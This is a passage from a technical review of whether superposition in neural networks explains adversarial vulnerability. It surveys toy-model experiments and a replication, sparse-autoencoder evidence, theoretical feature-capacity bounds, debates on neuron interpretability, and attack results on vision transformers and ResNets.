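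### Do real attacks match the formula?

Stevinson and colleagues ran PGD on trained networks of three sizes and compared the successful attacks with the formula. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random changes, the average was zero. Adding biases and a ReLU to the output did not change the figures for the two larger sizes.

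This match between the attacks and the formula is nearly automatic in a linear network, because PGD follows the gradient, and the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s). The cosine falls below 1 mainly because PGD can move toward any of several rival classes. An independent team repeated the experiments in 2026 and obtained cosines of 1.00 at all three sizes, probably because it let PGD continue after the first wrong answer. When the team chose the target class in advance, the cosine exceeded 0.96 even for attacks that failed. Attacks also matched the formula in networks with a dimension for every class, where they could not succeed. The match therefore confirms the form of the best attack, but not that superposition makes it work.

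Attacks that do not compute gradients provide a somewhat better test. Stevinson and colleagues tried two on the largest networks. One estimates the gradient by trying small changes, and its average cosine with the formula was 0.79. The other searches at random and keeps the changes that work, and its cosine was 0.55. In the replication, random changes that happened to fool a network of this size had a cosine of 0.21.

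Another experiment kept one class perpendicular to all the others during training. PGD attacks on the other classes left the evidence for the perpendicular class unchanged. The formula predicts this too, since the overlap is zero, but the comparison is within a single network and shows that irrelevant evidence influences the answer only through overlaps.

### Giving every class its own dimension

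The most direct test is to remove the superposition. When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, they learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. This is because the scores are proportional to the true totals when the directions are perpendicular and equally long, so an attacker can change the network's answer only by also changing the right answer.

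They then fixed the number of dimensions and added classes. The table gives robust accuracy in the original study and the replication. Robust accuracy is the percentage of inputs that a network classifies correctly under an attack of length 0.2.

| Classes per dimension (k/m) | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
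| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Robust accuracy falls in every column, so the replication confirms the trend. The figures differ by up to 19 percentage points, which the replicating team traced to two causes. It trained its networks for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which made the two-dimensional ones more robust. It also used stronger attacks, with the random starting points, larger steps and repeated attempts that the original paper describes but its published code omits, and this lowered most of the five-dimensional results. When the team ran the published code unaltered, robust accuracy in five dimensions rose from 95% to 97% between one and two classes per dimension, then fell steeply.

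Robust accuracy in the first row is 98.7% and 92%, not 100%, even though no attacks succeed when each class has its own dimension. The definitions explain part of this gap. A successful attack must leave the right answer unchanged, whereas Stevinson and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly after the attack. An input that the network already got wrong therefore lowers robust accuracy without counting as a successful attack, and so does one whose right answer the attack changed.

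However, perturbations that change the correct answer cannot explain the figures. With two classes, a perturbation of length 0.2 can close any gap in evidence smaller than 0.28, and more than a quarter of inputs have a gap that small. If the percentages included these cases, even a perfect network would score below 75%. The calculations therefore probably left them out, and the shortfall more likely comes from imperfect training. A network that makes a few mistakes on clean inputs, or whose directions are not quite perpendicular, will fail on some inputs where the evidence for the classes is nearly equal. If so, the result of zero applies to networks that have learned the task almost exactly, and ordinary training runs come close to it.

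The table also shows that k/m alone does not determine robustness. With three classes per dimension, the original study found robust accuracy of 31% in two dimensions and 59% in five. This is probably because directions can be spread further apart when there are more dimensions. Six directions spread evenly around a plane are 60° apart, so each overlaps with its neighbours by 0.5. In five dimensions, 15 directions can be arranged so that no two overlap by more than 0.2. An attack succeeds if any one wrong class scores highest, so overlap with the nearest classes matters more than the average overlap.

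### Why attacks transfer between networks

Attacks designed for one network often fool another that was trained separately. Elhage and colleagues suggested that correlations in the data cause this. To test that explanation, Stevinson and colleagues trained networks with seven classes and two dimensions on three kinds of data.

In the first kind of data, the inputs were independent of each other. In the second, the classes came in pairs, and evidence for one member of a pair always appeared with evidence for the other. In the third, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring tended to be active together. The researchers trained ten networks on each kind of data and compared all 45 pairs of networks within each kind.

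When the inputs were independent, any layout that kept the classes apart worked, so different networks placed the same class next to different neighbours, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes raised the rate to 33%. With the ring data, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The replication found the same trend, but its transfer rates for the paired and ring data differed from the original ones.

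Proposition 2 covers the extreme case, in which one network's arrangement of features is a rotated or mirrored copy of another's. The same changes to the input are then the best attacks on both networks, because rotating or mirroring all the directions together preserves every overlap, and the formula in Proposition 1 depends only on overlaps. When the arrangements differ, the effects of an input change can add up in one network and cancel out in the other.

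Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by networks learning the same fragile patterns from the same data. In this task, all the networks trained on independent inputs learned the same rule from the same kind of data, but the 5% figure shows that attacks rarely transferred between them, so shared data were not enough. In larger networks of this kind, it took strong correlations to fix the arrangement. With 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the correlation between two networks' lists of overlaps was 0.80 for the ring, but only 0.25 for paired inputs and 0.17 for independent ones.

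### Do correlated features avoid each other?

Stevinson and colleagues attributed these arrangements to "interference avoidance", the idea that features that are often active together take directions that interfere with each other as little as possible. In their networks with paired classes, the two classes in each pair ended up at right angles to each other.

In the replication, by contrast, classes that were often active together tilted towards each other in both the paired and the ring data. The team then varied how often the members of a pair appeared together and how many dimensions the network had. When the network had plenty of dimensions, the members stayed close to perpendicular. When dimensions were scarce, the members moved closer together as they appeared together more often, until the classes had collapsed onto roughly three shared directions.

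This fits the earlier toy experiments better than a general rule of avoidance does. According to Elhage and colleagues, correlated features become perpendicular if there is enough room, lie side by side if there is less, and merge into one direction if there is less still. When they stored three correlated pairs in two dimensions, no pair merged when features were present on less than 5% of inputs, and all three merged above about 25%. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features with ring-shaped correlations. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle with related features next to each other. With six to ten dimensions they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were perpendicular.

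Merging two features can help when they nearly always occur together, but it makes them hard to tell apart. If two class directions overlap by 0.9, adding one unit of evidence for the first class changes the gap between their scores by only 0.1. One unit of evidence for a third class can change it by as much as 0.45, if that class's direction lines up with the difference between the other two. An attacker could therefore change which of the two classes scores higher by using mostly irrelevant evidence.

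The explanation of transfer is compatible with either account. It requires correlations to push different networks towards the same arrangement, which can happen whether related features move apart or together.

### Could the data explain the results?

Like the 2022 experiment, the one by Gorton and Lewis changed the test data along with the amount of superposition, so the results could partly reflect sparse inputs being easier to attack. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparsity should instead make attacks harder, because when fewer features are active, more ReLUs are at zero and the network responds to less of the attack. The attack budget was also smaller on sparser inputs, which should make those attacks weaker still.

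That argument is reasonable, but it relies on their having thought of every effect that sparsity might have. They also point to the adversarially trained networks, which had less superposition and were less vulnerable than ordinary networks on data of the same sparsity. This comparison holds the data fixed, but adversarial training could have improved robustness in other ways, and those networks were more robust than their superposition alone would predict.

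Stevinson and colleagues answer the objection better because they also changed the width of the bottleneck. Their networks with 8 classes in 2 dimensions had a robust accuracy of 11.1%, while those with 10 classes in 5 dimensions had 87.2%. The replication found 18.7% and 70.5%. The two tasks are almost the same, and the one with more classes should if anything be slightly harder, so a difference in the data can hardly explain such a large gap.

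A narrower bottleneck also reduces a network's capacity, and the two effects are hard to separate here. A linear network with fewer dimensions than classes cannot compute every total exactly. Shi and colleagues note that giving every class its own dimension removes this shortage along with the superposition. But a shortage of capacity alone should also cause errors on ordinary inputs. In the replication, networks with six classes in two dimensions classified 99.8% of clean inputs correctly and only 50.4% under attack. Networks that represented only two of the classes, each in its own dimension, would have misclassified most clean inputs. Overlapping the classes avoided nearly all of those errors but made the networks vulnerable to attack.

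For this task, superposition is sufficient to make an otherwise accurate network vulnerable, but none of these experiments shows that it is necessary. Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks to exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, which may be interference in a network with too few dimensions for its features and something else in a network with enough.

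## Do trained networks store features this way?

Features overlap in toy networks because researchers give the networks more features than dimensions and a task that rewards storing them all. Nobody chooses the features of a network trained on photographs or text, so researchers have to study the trained network to find out whether its features overlap. Evidence of overlap persuaded much of the field, but three challenges to that evidence appeared in October and November 2026.

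### Crowded output layers

The simplest evidence is that ResNet-18 and Llama 3 8B have more outputs than dimensions in their final hidden layer, so their readout directions must overlap. But this doesn't show that the layers below store features in superposition, because a small set of features can serve many outputs.

Suppose a layer has three dimensions and uses each for one property of an animal: furry or not, large or not, striped or not. Each property is +1 or −1, and the three directions are at right angles, so the properties don't interfere with each other. The layer can tell eight kinds of animal apart. The readout vector for furry, large, unstriped animals is (1, 1, −1), which gives those animals a score of 3 and every other kind a score of at most 1. The eight readout vectors overlap only because the animals have properties in common. To change the network's answer, an attacker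 has to change the sign of a property, which would also change the right answer.

ResNet-18 might represent 512 perpendicular properties and combine them into 1,000 classes. This would be superposition only if the classes, rather than the properties, count as the features. Only evidence from the inner layers can show whether the properties themselves overlap.

### What dictionary learning shows

Most of that evidence comes from dictionary learning, usually with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In a transformer, the neurons are in the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which read from the residual stream, apply a nonlinear function and write the result back. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with one such layer. On an interpretability scale from 0 to 14, the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about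 what it did. The features that an SAE extracted from the same layer were much easier to interpret.

This suggests that the SAE found directions that were hard to see in individual neurons, but it doesn't show how many features the layer holds. Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE more entries than the layer had neurons because they already believed that the layer used superposition. A larger SAE also tends to split one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of entries in use doesn't tell us how many features the network has.

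SAEs also miss a good deal of what a layer contains. Bushnaq (2024) wrote in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activations at one point in a language model's residual stream with a reconstruction from the best SAEs of the time usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Bushnaq added that an SAE could miss half of the features, or even nine-tenths, and still raise the prediction error by only a fraction of a unit. The missing part could be features the SAE failed to find, or structure that does not consist of directions.

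*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a more principled way to decide which dictionary is right. It assumes that a layer's activations are exact sums of a few feature directions, and that the features occur in every combination. Any dictionary with fewer entries than there are features must then use twice as many entries to describe some inputs. For example, suppose a plane contains features at 0°, 45° and 90°, and one is active at a time. A dictionary with only the 0° and 90° directions can describe every activation, but it needs both entries to describe the 45° feature. If researchers found this doubling in a trained network, it would be good evidence that they had found the network's own features. But the theorem requires perfect reconstruction, which SAEs don't achieve.

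### How many features a layer could hold

Theory can at least establish how many features a layer can store. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a single dot product can recover each feature's strength from that vector. Compressed sensing needs only linear representation, because its decoder can be any algorithm. But if the next layer is to use a feature directly, the network needs something close to linear accessibility.

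The theorem covers a layer with m dimensions and n features, of which at most k are active on any input, with strengths between −1 and 1. Each linear readout must be within ε of the feature's true strength for every combination of k features. For a fixed ε, m proportional to k² log n is enough, and m must be at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) log(n/k). Compressed sensing requires only a constant multiple of k log(n/k). In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but for a given m, a linear readout allows far fewer features to be active at once.

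The proof that k² log n is enough uses random directions. If every entry of every vector is 1/√m or −1/√m, chosen at random, a given pair overlaps by more than μ with probability at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are about n²/2 pairs, so the probability that any of them does is at most n²e^(−mμ²/2). This is below 1 once m exceeds 4 ln(n)/μ², so a set of directions with no overlap above μ must exist. If μ is ε/k, k active features can add at most ε to any readout, even if all the overlaps have the same sign.

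For a layer as wide as Llama 3 8B's residual stream, with a million features and an allowed error of 0.5, this formula guarantees accurate readouts for up to four active features. A fifth would raise the required width from about 3,500 dimensions to about 5,500. Doubling the total number of features to two million would still allow four active ones.

A passage of text surely has more than four features, but the guarantee covers every combination, while training mostly rewards a network for handling typical ones. Suppose 100 of the million features are active at full strength, and their directions are random. The false reading on an absent feature is typically about 0.16, which a bias can remove. If the active features are the 100 that overlap most with the absent one, the false reading is about 6.2. A layer can therefore be reliable on ordinary text and badly wrong on certain combinations,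 as premises 2 and 3 of the adversarial argument require. This calculation does not show whether any text could activate those 100 features together.

The proof of the lower limit shows that no arrangement avoids such combinations. The table of each feature's effect on each readout has values near 1 on the diagonal and rank at most m. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that a large table with such a diagonal must have high rank if all its other values are tiny. Garg and colleagues applied this theorem to every sufficiently large group of features and found that each group contains at least one pair that interferes noticeably. It follows from a counting argument that at least 2k features interfere with some readout, and at least k of them push it in the same direction. Activating those k together produces an error larger than ε. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a bias and an activation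 function such as a ReLU does not significantly increase the number of features that fit.

Their work also corrects a simplification in the formula used so far, which reads feature j by projecting onto the same direction vⱼ that represents it. A network can read a feature with a different direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), so the two overlap by 0.6. A later layer can read "cat" with the vector (1, −0.75) and "happy" with (0, 1.25). Each readout gives 1 for its own feature and 0 for the other, so the features don't interfere. Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's readout vector and another's representation vector. Researchers who measure only the angles between an SAE's decoder directions can therefore overestimate it.

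Separate readout vectors cannot eliminate all interference when there are more features than dimensions. The readout vectors in the example also have length 1.25 instead of 1, so an arbitrary change to the activation can move each readout by 25% more, which would help an attacker who can produce such changes. Garg and colleagues proved that if all the vectors have lengths close to 1 and the error is small, different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

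### Are the neurons already clean?

A layer that can store features in superposition does not necessarily do so. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, helped produce the evidence that first convinced many people that networks use superposition. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he now argues that he and others misread that evidence.

That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. One of its neurons responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape shared by both. In another part of the network, a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah thought the network stored the car feature this way so that later neurons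 could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed especially muddled, with almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames architectural problems for making the later layers overflow, and weak interpretability tools for making the result look worse. When he trained the network with the same data and number of parameters, but with later improvements designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

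He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Under the superposition account, the smaller versions should have put more unrelated things on each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each kind. This resembles the toy networks that merged correlated features when they ran short of dimensions. Toy networks with independent features had no related concepts to merge, so they may exaggerate how often real networks pack unrelated features together.

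Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90% of these halves had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He explains most of the apparent mixing as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually extends to neighbouring concepts. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

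Two later studies support part of this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest that it mixes two topics, but it adds the word "John" in response to both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

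Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a mixture-of-experts model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. In such a model, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than any other, though they accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

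Other researchers are less convinced. According to the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that Cammarata's essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the results but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether they apply to those companies' models.

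*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The study also found that the model Tigges and colleagues used keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%, when the count includes an expert that processes every token.

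This dispute is mostly about whether people can interpret neurons, while interference depends on whether features share dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* emphasises that these are different claims. The audits also concentrate on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. False readings from small overlaps would appear mainly among the weak activations, which their experiment removed. Loss rose only slightly, which shows that weak activations matter little on ordinary text, as expected from premise 2. An attacker might still be able to make many of them add up.

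Having neurons that each represented a single feature would not prevent overlap in the residual stream either. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons that write to a residual stream of 5,376 dimensions, so their output directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. Many neurons may share a direction because they contribute the same concept, but avoiding overlap completely would require an average of about 250 neurons per distinct direction.

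Cammarata's argument is more damaging to the interference hypothesis in image classifiers, because InceptionV1 has no residual stream. Goodfellow and colleagues used this network, also called GoogLeNet, for their best-known attack, in which an imperceptible change to an image of a panda made the network classify it as a gibbon. InceptionV1 computes 1,000 class scores from 1,024 dimensions, so even its output layer has enough dimensions to give each class its own perpendicular direction. If its inner layers do not superpose features, its vulnerability must have some other main cause. Attacking Cammarata's retrained versions would help test this. If the network with cleaner neurons is as easy to fool as the original, interference between mixed features is unlikely to be the main cause of the original's vulnerability.

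### Superposition in the residual stream only

Linda Linsefors, who has worked on toy models of computation in superposition, takes a position between Cammarata's and the standard view. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), she expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons. Her claim concerns well-trained models at or near full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a model with spare capacity.

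Linsefors's main reason is that noise would build up. A network has to compute with its features as well as store them, and if they overlapped everywhere, each step would add more interference. Suppose, for illustration, that 32 successive layers each added an independent error of 0.16, the typical figure from the example above, and nothing removed it. The combined error would be about 0.9, nearly as large as a feature at full strength. A network could use some of its neurons to correct these errors, but she thinks this would probably take more neurons than the overlap saves.

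She also argues that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLP layers do. It has to carry the results of earlier layers to all the later ones, while an MLP layer holds only its own intermediate results and is usually several times wider. Her remaining evidence comes from VPD, a method developed at Goodfire for splitting a network's weights into components. VPD found fewer components in use in the MLP layers than there were neurons. This evidence is weaker because it depends on VPD finding all the components that matter.

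Language models seem to know more facts than they have neurons. This doesn't require giving each fact its own direction, because each neuron has thousands of weights, so a layer can store many more facts than it has neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu et al., 2026) derives the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training. To store F facts, this MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to F log F, which is the theoretical optimum and close to what earlier studies measured in trained language models. Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For instance, several facts about people called John can share the neuron that adds "John".

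Sharing weights can still cause errors. A Hebbian memory stores each association as a small addition to the same weights, so recalling one also partly recalls others with similar cues. This interference comes from the shared weights, not from packing more features into a layer's activations than the layer has neurons.

If Linsefors is right, most of the interference hypothesis survives for transformers. Every MLP layer takes its input from the residual stream, so overlapping directions there could produce false readings even in neurons without superposition. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, make the related point that even perfectly separated features would acquire unwanted connections in the weights by writing to and reading from such a narrow stream. Gorton and Lewis's argument that errors compound from layer to layer would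 become weaker, because neurons without superposition could block small false readings before they spread.

### A direction with four meanings

The calculations of overlap all assume that features are directions. John Hewitt of Columbia University questions this assumption. His experiments use steering vectors, which researchers add to a language model's activations to change its behaviour. If a vector represents negative sentiment, adding it should make the model's answers more negative, and adding more should strengthen the effect.

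Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards only one of four tasks at a time, depending on how much of the vector he adds. This conflicts with the idea that a vector's length represents the intensity of a feature. He also found two vectors that each steer towards a different task but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third task, which conflicts with the idea that adding vectors combines their features.

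Hewitt anticipated the objection that these vectors are unnatural because an optimiser searched for them. He replied that vectors from SAEs or from averaging activations are no more natural, and that optimised vectors are better at steering. He invited critics to define naturalness in a way that rules out his counterexamples.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) used SAEs to split steering vectors into features, testing 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. This could mean that a vector can steer a model without containing the feature it seems to represent, in which case Hewitt's vectors may reveal little about features. It could also mean that the SAEs failed to find the right features.

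Hewitt's results are also compatible with features being stored as directions. Elhage and colleagues specify that only the step from features to activations has to be linear, so later layers can process the activations nonlinearly. Suppose a layer stores one number a along a single direction. Three ReLU neurons in the next layer can compute how far a exceeds 1, 2 and 3. Adding the first and third results and subtracting twice the second gives an output that is positive only when a is between 1 and 3. More neurons could produce other outputs at higher values of a, so one direction could have different effects at different strengths even though the layer stores a linearly.

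Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear, and cites Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear, and a weak one, that some are. The interference account requires only the weak hypothesis, as long as enough of the linear features share dimensions. If the weak hypothesis were also false, the activation vector would not be a weighted sum of feature directions. The overlap between two features would then have no clear meaning, and the formula for interference could not predict which attacks succeed. Concepts might still disturb one another, but explaining how would require a different theory.

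Even if ordinary activations behave like sums of feature directions, Hewitt's experiments suggest that unusual ones may not. His search for steering vectors resembles an adversarial attack, because it uses gradients to find activations that the network would rarely produce itself. The interference hypothesis has to predict the network's behaviour under these same conditions. Its predictions are most reliable for very small changes, since a ReLU network is exactly linear close to almost any input. A larger change can switch many neurons on or off, and overlaps calculated from the original activation may then be a poor guide to the outcome. A small change to an image can grow as it passes through the layers, but the problem is greatest for jailbreaks, which can replace the whole prompt.

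## Evidence from image classifiers

The interference hypothesis is harder to test on photographs than on toy data because nobody knows in advance which features a classifier uses. The last layer is an exception because its weights contain one readout direction for each class. Stevinson and colleagues studied attacks on that layer, and Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders to study the layers before it. Both groups found signs of overlap in successful attacks, but neither showed that overlap causes much of the vulnerability. Two rival explanations also fit many of the same results.

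### How attacks follow the overlaps

Stevinson and colleagues worked mainly with vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into small patches and process them much as a language model processes words. They trained ViTs from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and inserted a linear bottleneck with m dimensions just before the class scores. The ten readout directions have to share a plane when m = 2, but each could have its own dimension when m = 10.

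For each successful attack, they compared two profiles with one entry per class. If the attack changes the pixels by δ and moves the answer from class s to class t, the entries for class c are

r_c = w_c·(w_t − w_s) and a_c = g_c·δ

Here w_c is the readout direction for class c, so the profile r depends only on the last layer's weights. The vector g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels, so a_c estimates how much the attack raises that score. The researchers left out the source and target classes, because their entries follow from the goal of the attack, and correlated the profiles over the remaining classes.

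In one example, an attack that changed a classifier's label from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. Across all successful attacks on CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 at m = 2 and 0.16 at m = 10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 at m = 20 to 0.34 at m = 100.

The tight bottlenecks also made the ViTs less accurate. They classified only about 58% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly at m = 2, against 89% at m = 10, so the profiles might have matched only because the networks were poor. Results from another architecture, ResNet-50, make this unlikely. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.5% at m = 2 and 97.2% at m = 10, yet the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed at 83% while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

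Part of the match follows from arithmetic. By the chain rule, a_c equals the dot product of w_c with the attack's estimated push on the bottleneck. Both profiles are therefore dot products with the same class directions, and they differ only if the push points in a different direction from w_t − w_s. In a plane, a push that favours the target over the source cannot point far from that direction. For ten class directions spaced evenly around a circle, a random push that favoured the target over the source would give a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 on average. The ViTs' correlation of 0.89 is higher, but by much less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

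The figure at m = 10 is low because the class directions were spread almost evenly. Their average overlap, ignoring sign, was 0.12, close to the 0.11 that ten directions have when they are spread as evenly as possible. In that arrangement, every other class overlaps equally with the source and the target, so the overlaps cancel in w_t − w_s and leave almost nothing to predict. On CIFAR-100 at m = 100, the average overlap was 0.06, six times the figure for even spacing. Some classes must have overlapped more than others, which may be why the correlation stayed at 0.34.

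### Stable patterns and weight decay

ViTs trained from different random starting weights had similar arrangements. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between their tables of overlaps was 0.99 at m = 2 and 0.80 at m = 10, and similar classes such as "cat" and "dog" were close together. This fits the toy-model results that the data shape the arrangement and that attacks transfer when arrangements match.

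The pattern disappeared in a much better classifier. Stevinson and colleagues took an existing ViT pretrained on about 15 million images, added the bottleneck and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, where its accuracy was close to 100%. The class directions were about equally far apart, and their order varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that the stable patterns come from classes that a network finds hard to tell apart, and this network hardly confused any. The consistency across ordinary ViTs may therefore apply more to moderately accurate classifiers than to the most accurate ones.

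They also trained ViTs without a bottleneck, so the layer before the class scores had 384 dimensions, far more than ten classes need. But training often leaves most of a layer's dimensions nearly unused, and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, strengthens this tendency. The researchers counted how many perpendicular directions they needed to cover 95% of the variation in the activations. As they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, that number fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

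A layer can therefore be crowded even when it looks wide. However, the correlation was only 0.14 at a weight decay of 0.1, the value used in the paper's other experiments. The pattern was weak in an ordinary training run and became clear only with unusually strong weight decay.

### Less overlap, but hardly more robustness

A high correlation shows which scores an attack changes as it proceeds, but not how often attacks succeed or whether they would fail without the overlaps.

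Robust accuracy is the more direct measure, and Stevinson and colleagues report it for the CIFAR-10 ViTs in an appendix table. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2 parts in 255. They also report accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated weather.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Average overlap | Profile correlation | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on damaged images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
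|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6 | 50.2 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 12.9 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5 | 74.8 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1 | 77.2 | 13.8 |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer the objection that a narrow bottleneck simply makes a weaker network. Accuracy on damaged images falls along with clean accuracy, but accuracy under attack is low everywhere. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability is not a general effect of reduced capacity.

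That conclusion is fair, but the same figures fit poorly with the interference hypothesis. Overlap in the last layer fell to a fifth of its original size, but accuracy under attack rose by only about two percentage points. Among the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, the share still classified correctly under attack fell from 20% to 15%. By contrast, in the toy networks with two dimensions, reducing the number of classes per dimension from four to one raised accuracy under attack from 11% to 99%.

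Three explanations could reconcile the results. The attack may have been strong enough to defeat almost any ordinary ViT, in which case a smaller budget might reveal a difference. The images that the narrowest network still got right were probably the easiest ones, which would raise its survival rate. And the bottleneck controls only the overlap between classes in the last layer, so interference in earlier layers could still be causing failures. But these experiments measured interference in the last layer, and overlap there cannot be the main reason that these ViTs were so easy to fool, because even with ten dimensions for ten classes they misclassified 86% of attacked images.

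### SAEs on ResNet-18

Gorton and Lewis looked at the earlier layers. They could not set the amount of superposition in a real network, so they compared versions of ResNet-18 that differed in robustness. Other researchers had trained these networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One was trained normally, and the rest were trained adversarially against attacks of increasing size. Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on the output of each network's four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 active entries per activation vector. At each setting, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. They take this as a sign that adversarial training had reduced superposition.

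They also counted how many SAE features were active on 100,000 images of each kind. In the last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average and PGD images activated 351, or 2.8 times as many. In the three earlier stages, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.4. These figures include a correction made in September 2025. The first version of the paper exaggerated the difference because of a plotting error.

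If an attack works by activating many overlapping features at once, it should increase the number of active features. But the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, raised the number in the last stage by only 2%. Gorton and Lewis suggest that PGD is better at exploiting interference that has built up over the layers. Checking this would require knowing how often each attack succeeded. If the single-step attack fooled the network on many images without activating extra features in the last stage, then the extra features are not needed for an error.

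The study also did not compare adversarial images with random noise. An SAE trained on clean images may need more entries to describe any unfamiliar activation, including one caused by random noise. PGD keeps raising the network's error after the answer has changed, so its images may be especially extreme.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not seem to filter out adversarial attacks. Stevinson and colleagues tested this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using attacked images that had all fooled it. They replaced the activations at one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction. CLIP still misclassified 98–99% of the images when they did this at any of three earlier layers, and 89% when they did it at the last. The SAE features therefore carried most of what made the attacks work, but the test does not show whether interference had activated those features.

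### What SAE error measures

Gorton and Lewis give three reasons for treating SAE error as a gauge of superposition. More superposition means more features for the SAE to learn, more features active on each image, and more cases where the SAE mistakes one feature for others. They could not think of any change to a network, apart from less superposition, that would lower the error.

There is at least one, a fall in the number of features active at once. A layer with 100 dimensions and 100 perpendicular features, 50 of which are active on each image at varying strengths, has no superposition. But an SAE that can use only eight entries will reconstruct it badly, because eight numbers cannot record 50 independent strengths. A layer with the same 100 dimensions and 500 overlapping features, only one of which is active at a time, has a great deal of superposition, yet an SAE with 800 entries could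 reconstruct it perfectly. Ranking the two layers' superposition by reconstruction error would therefore put them in the wrong order.

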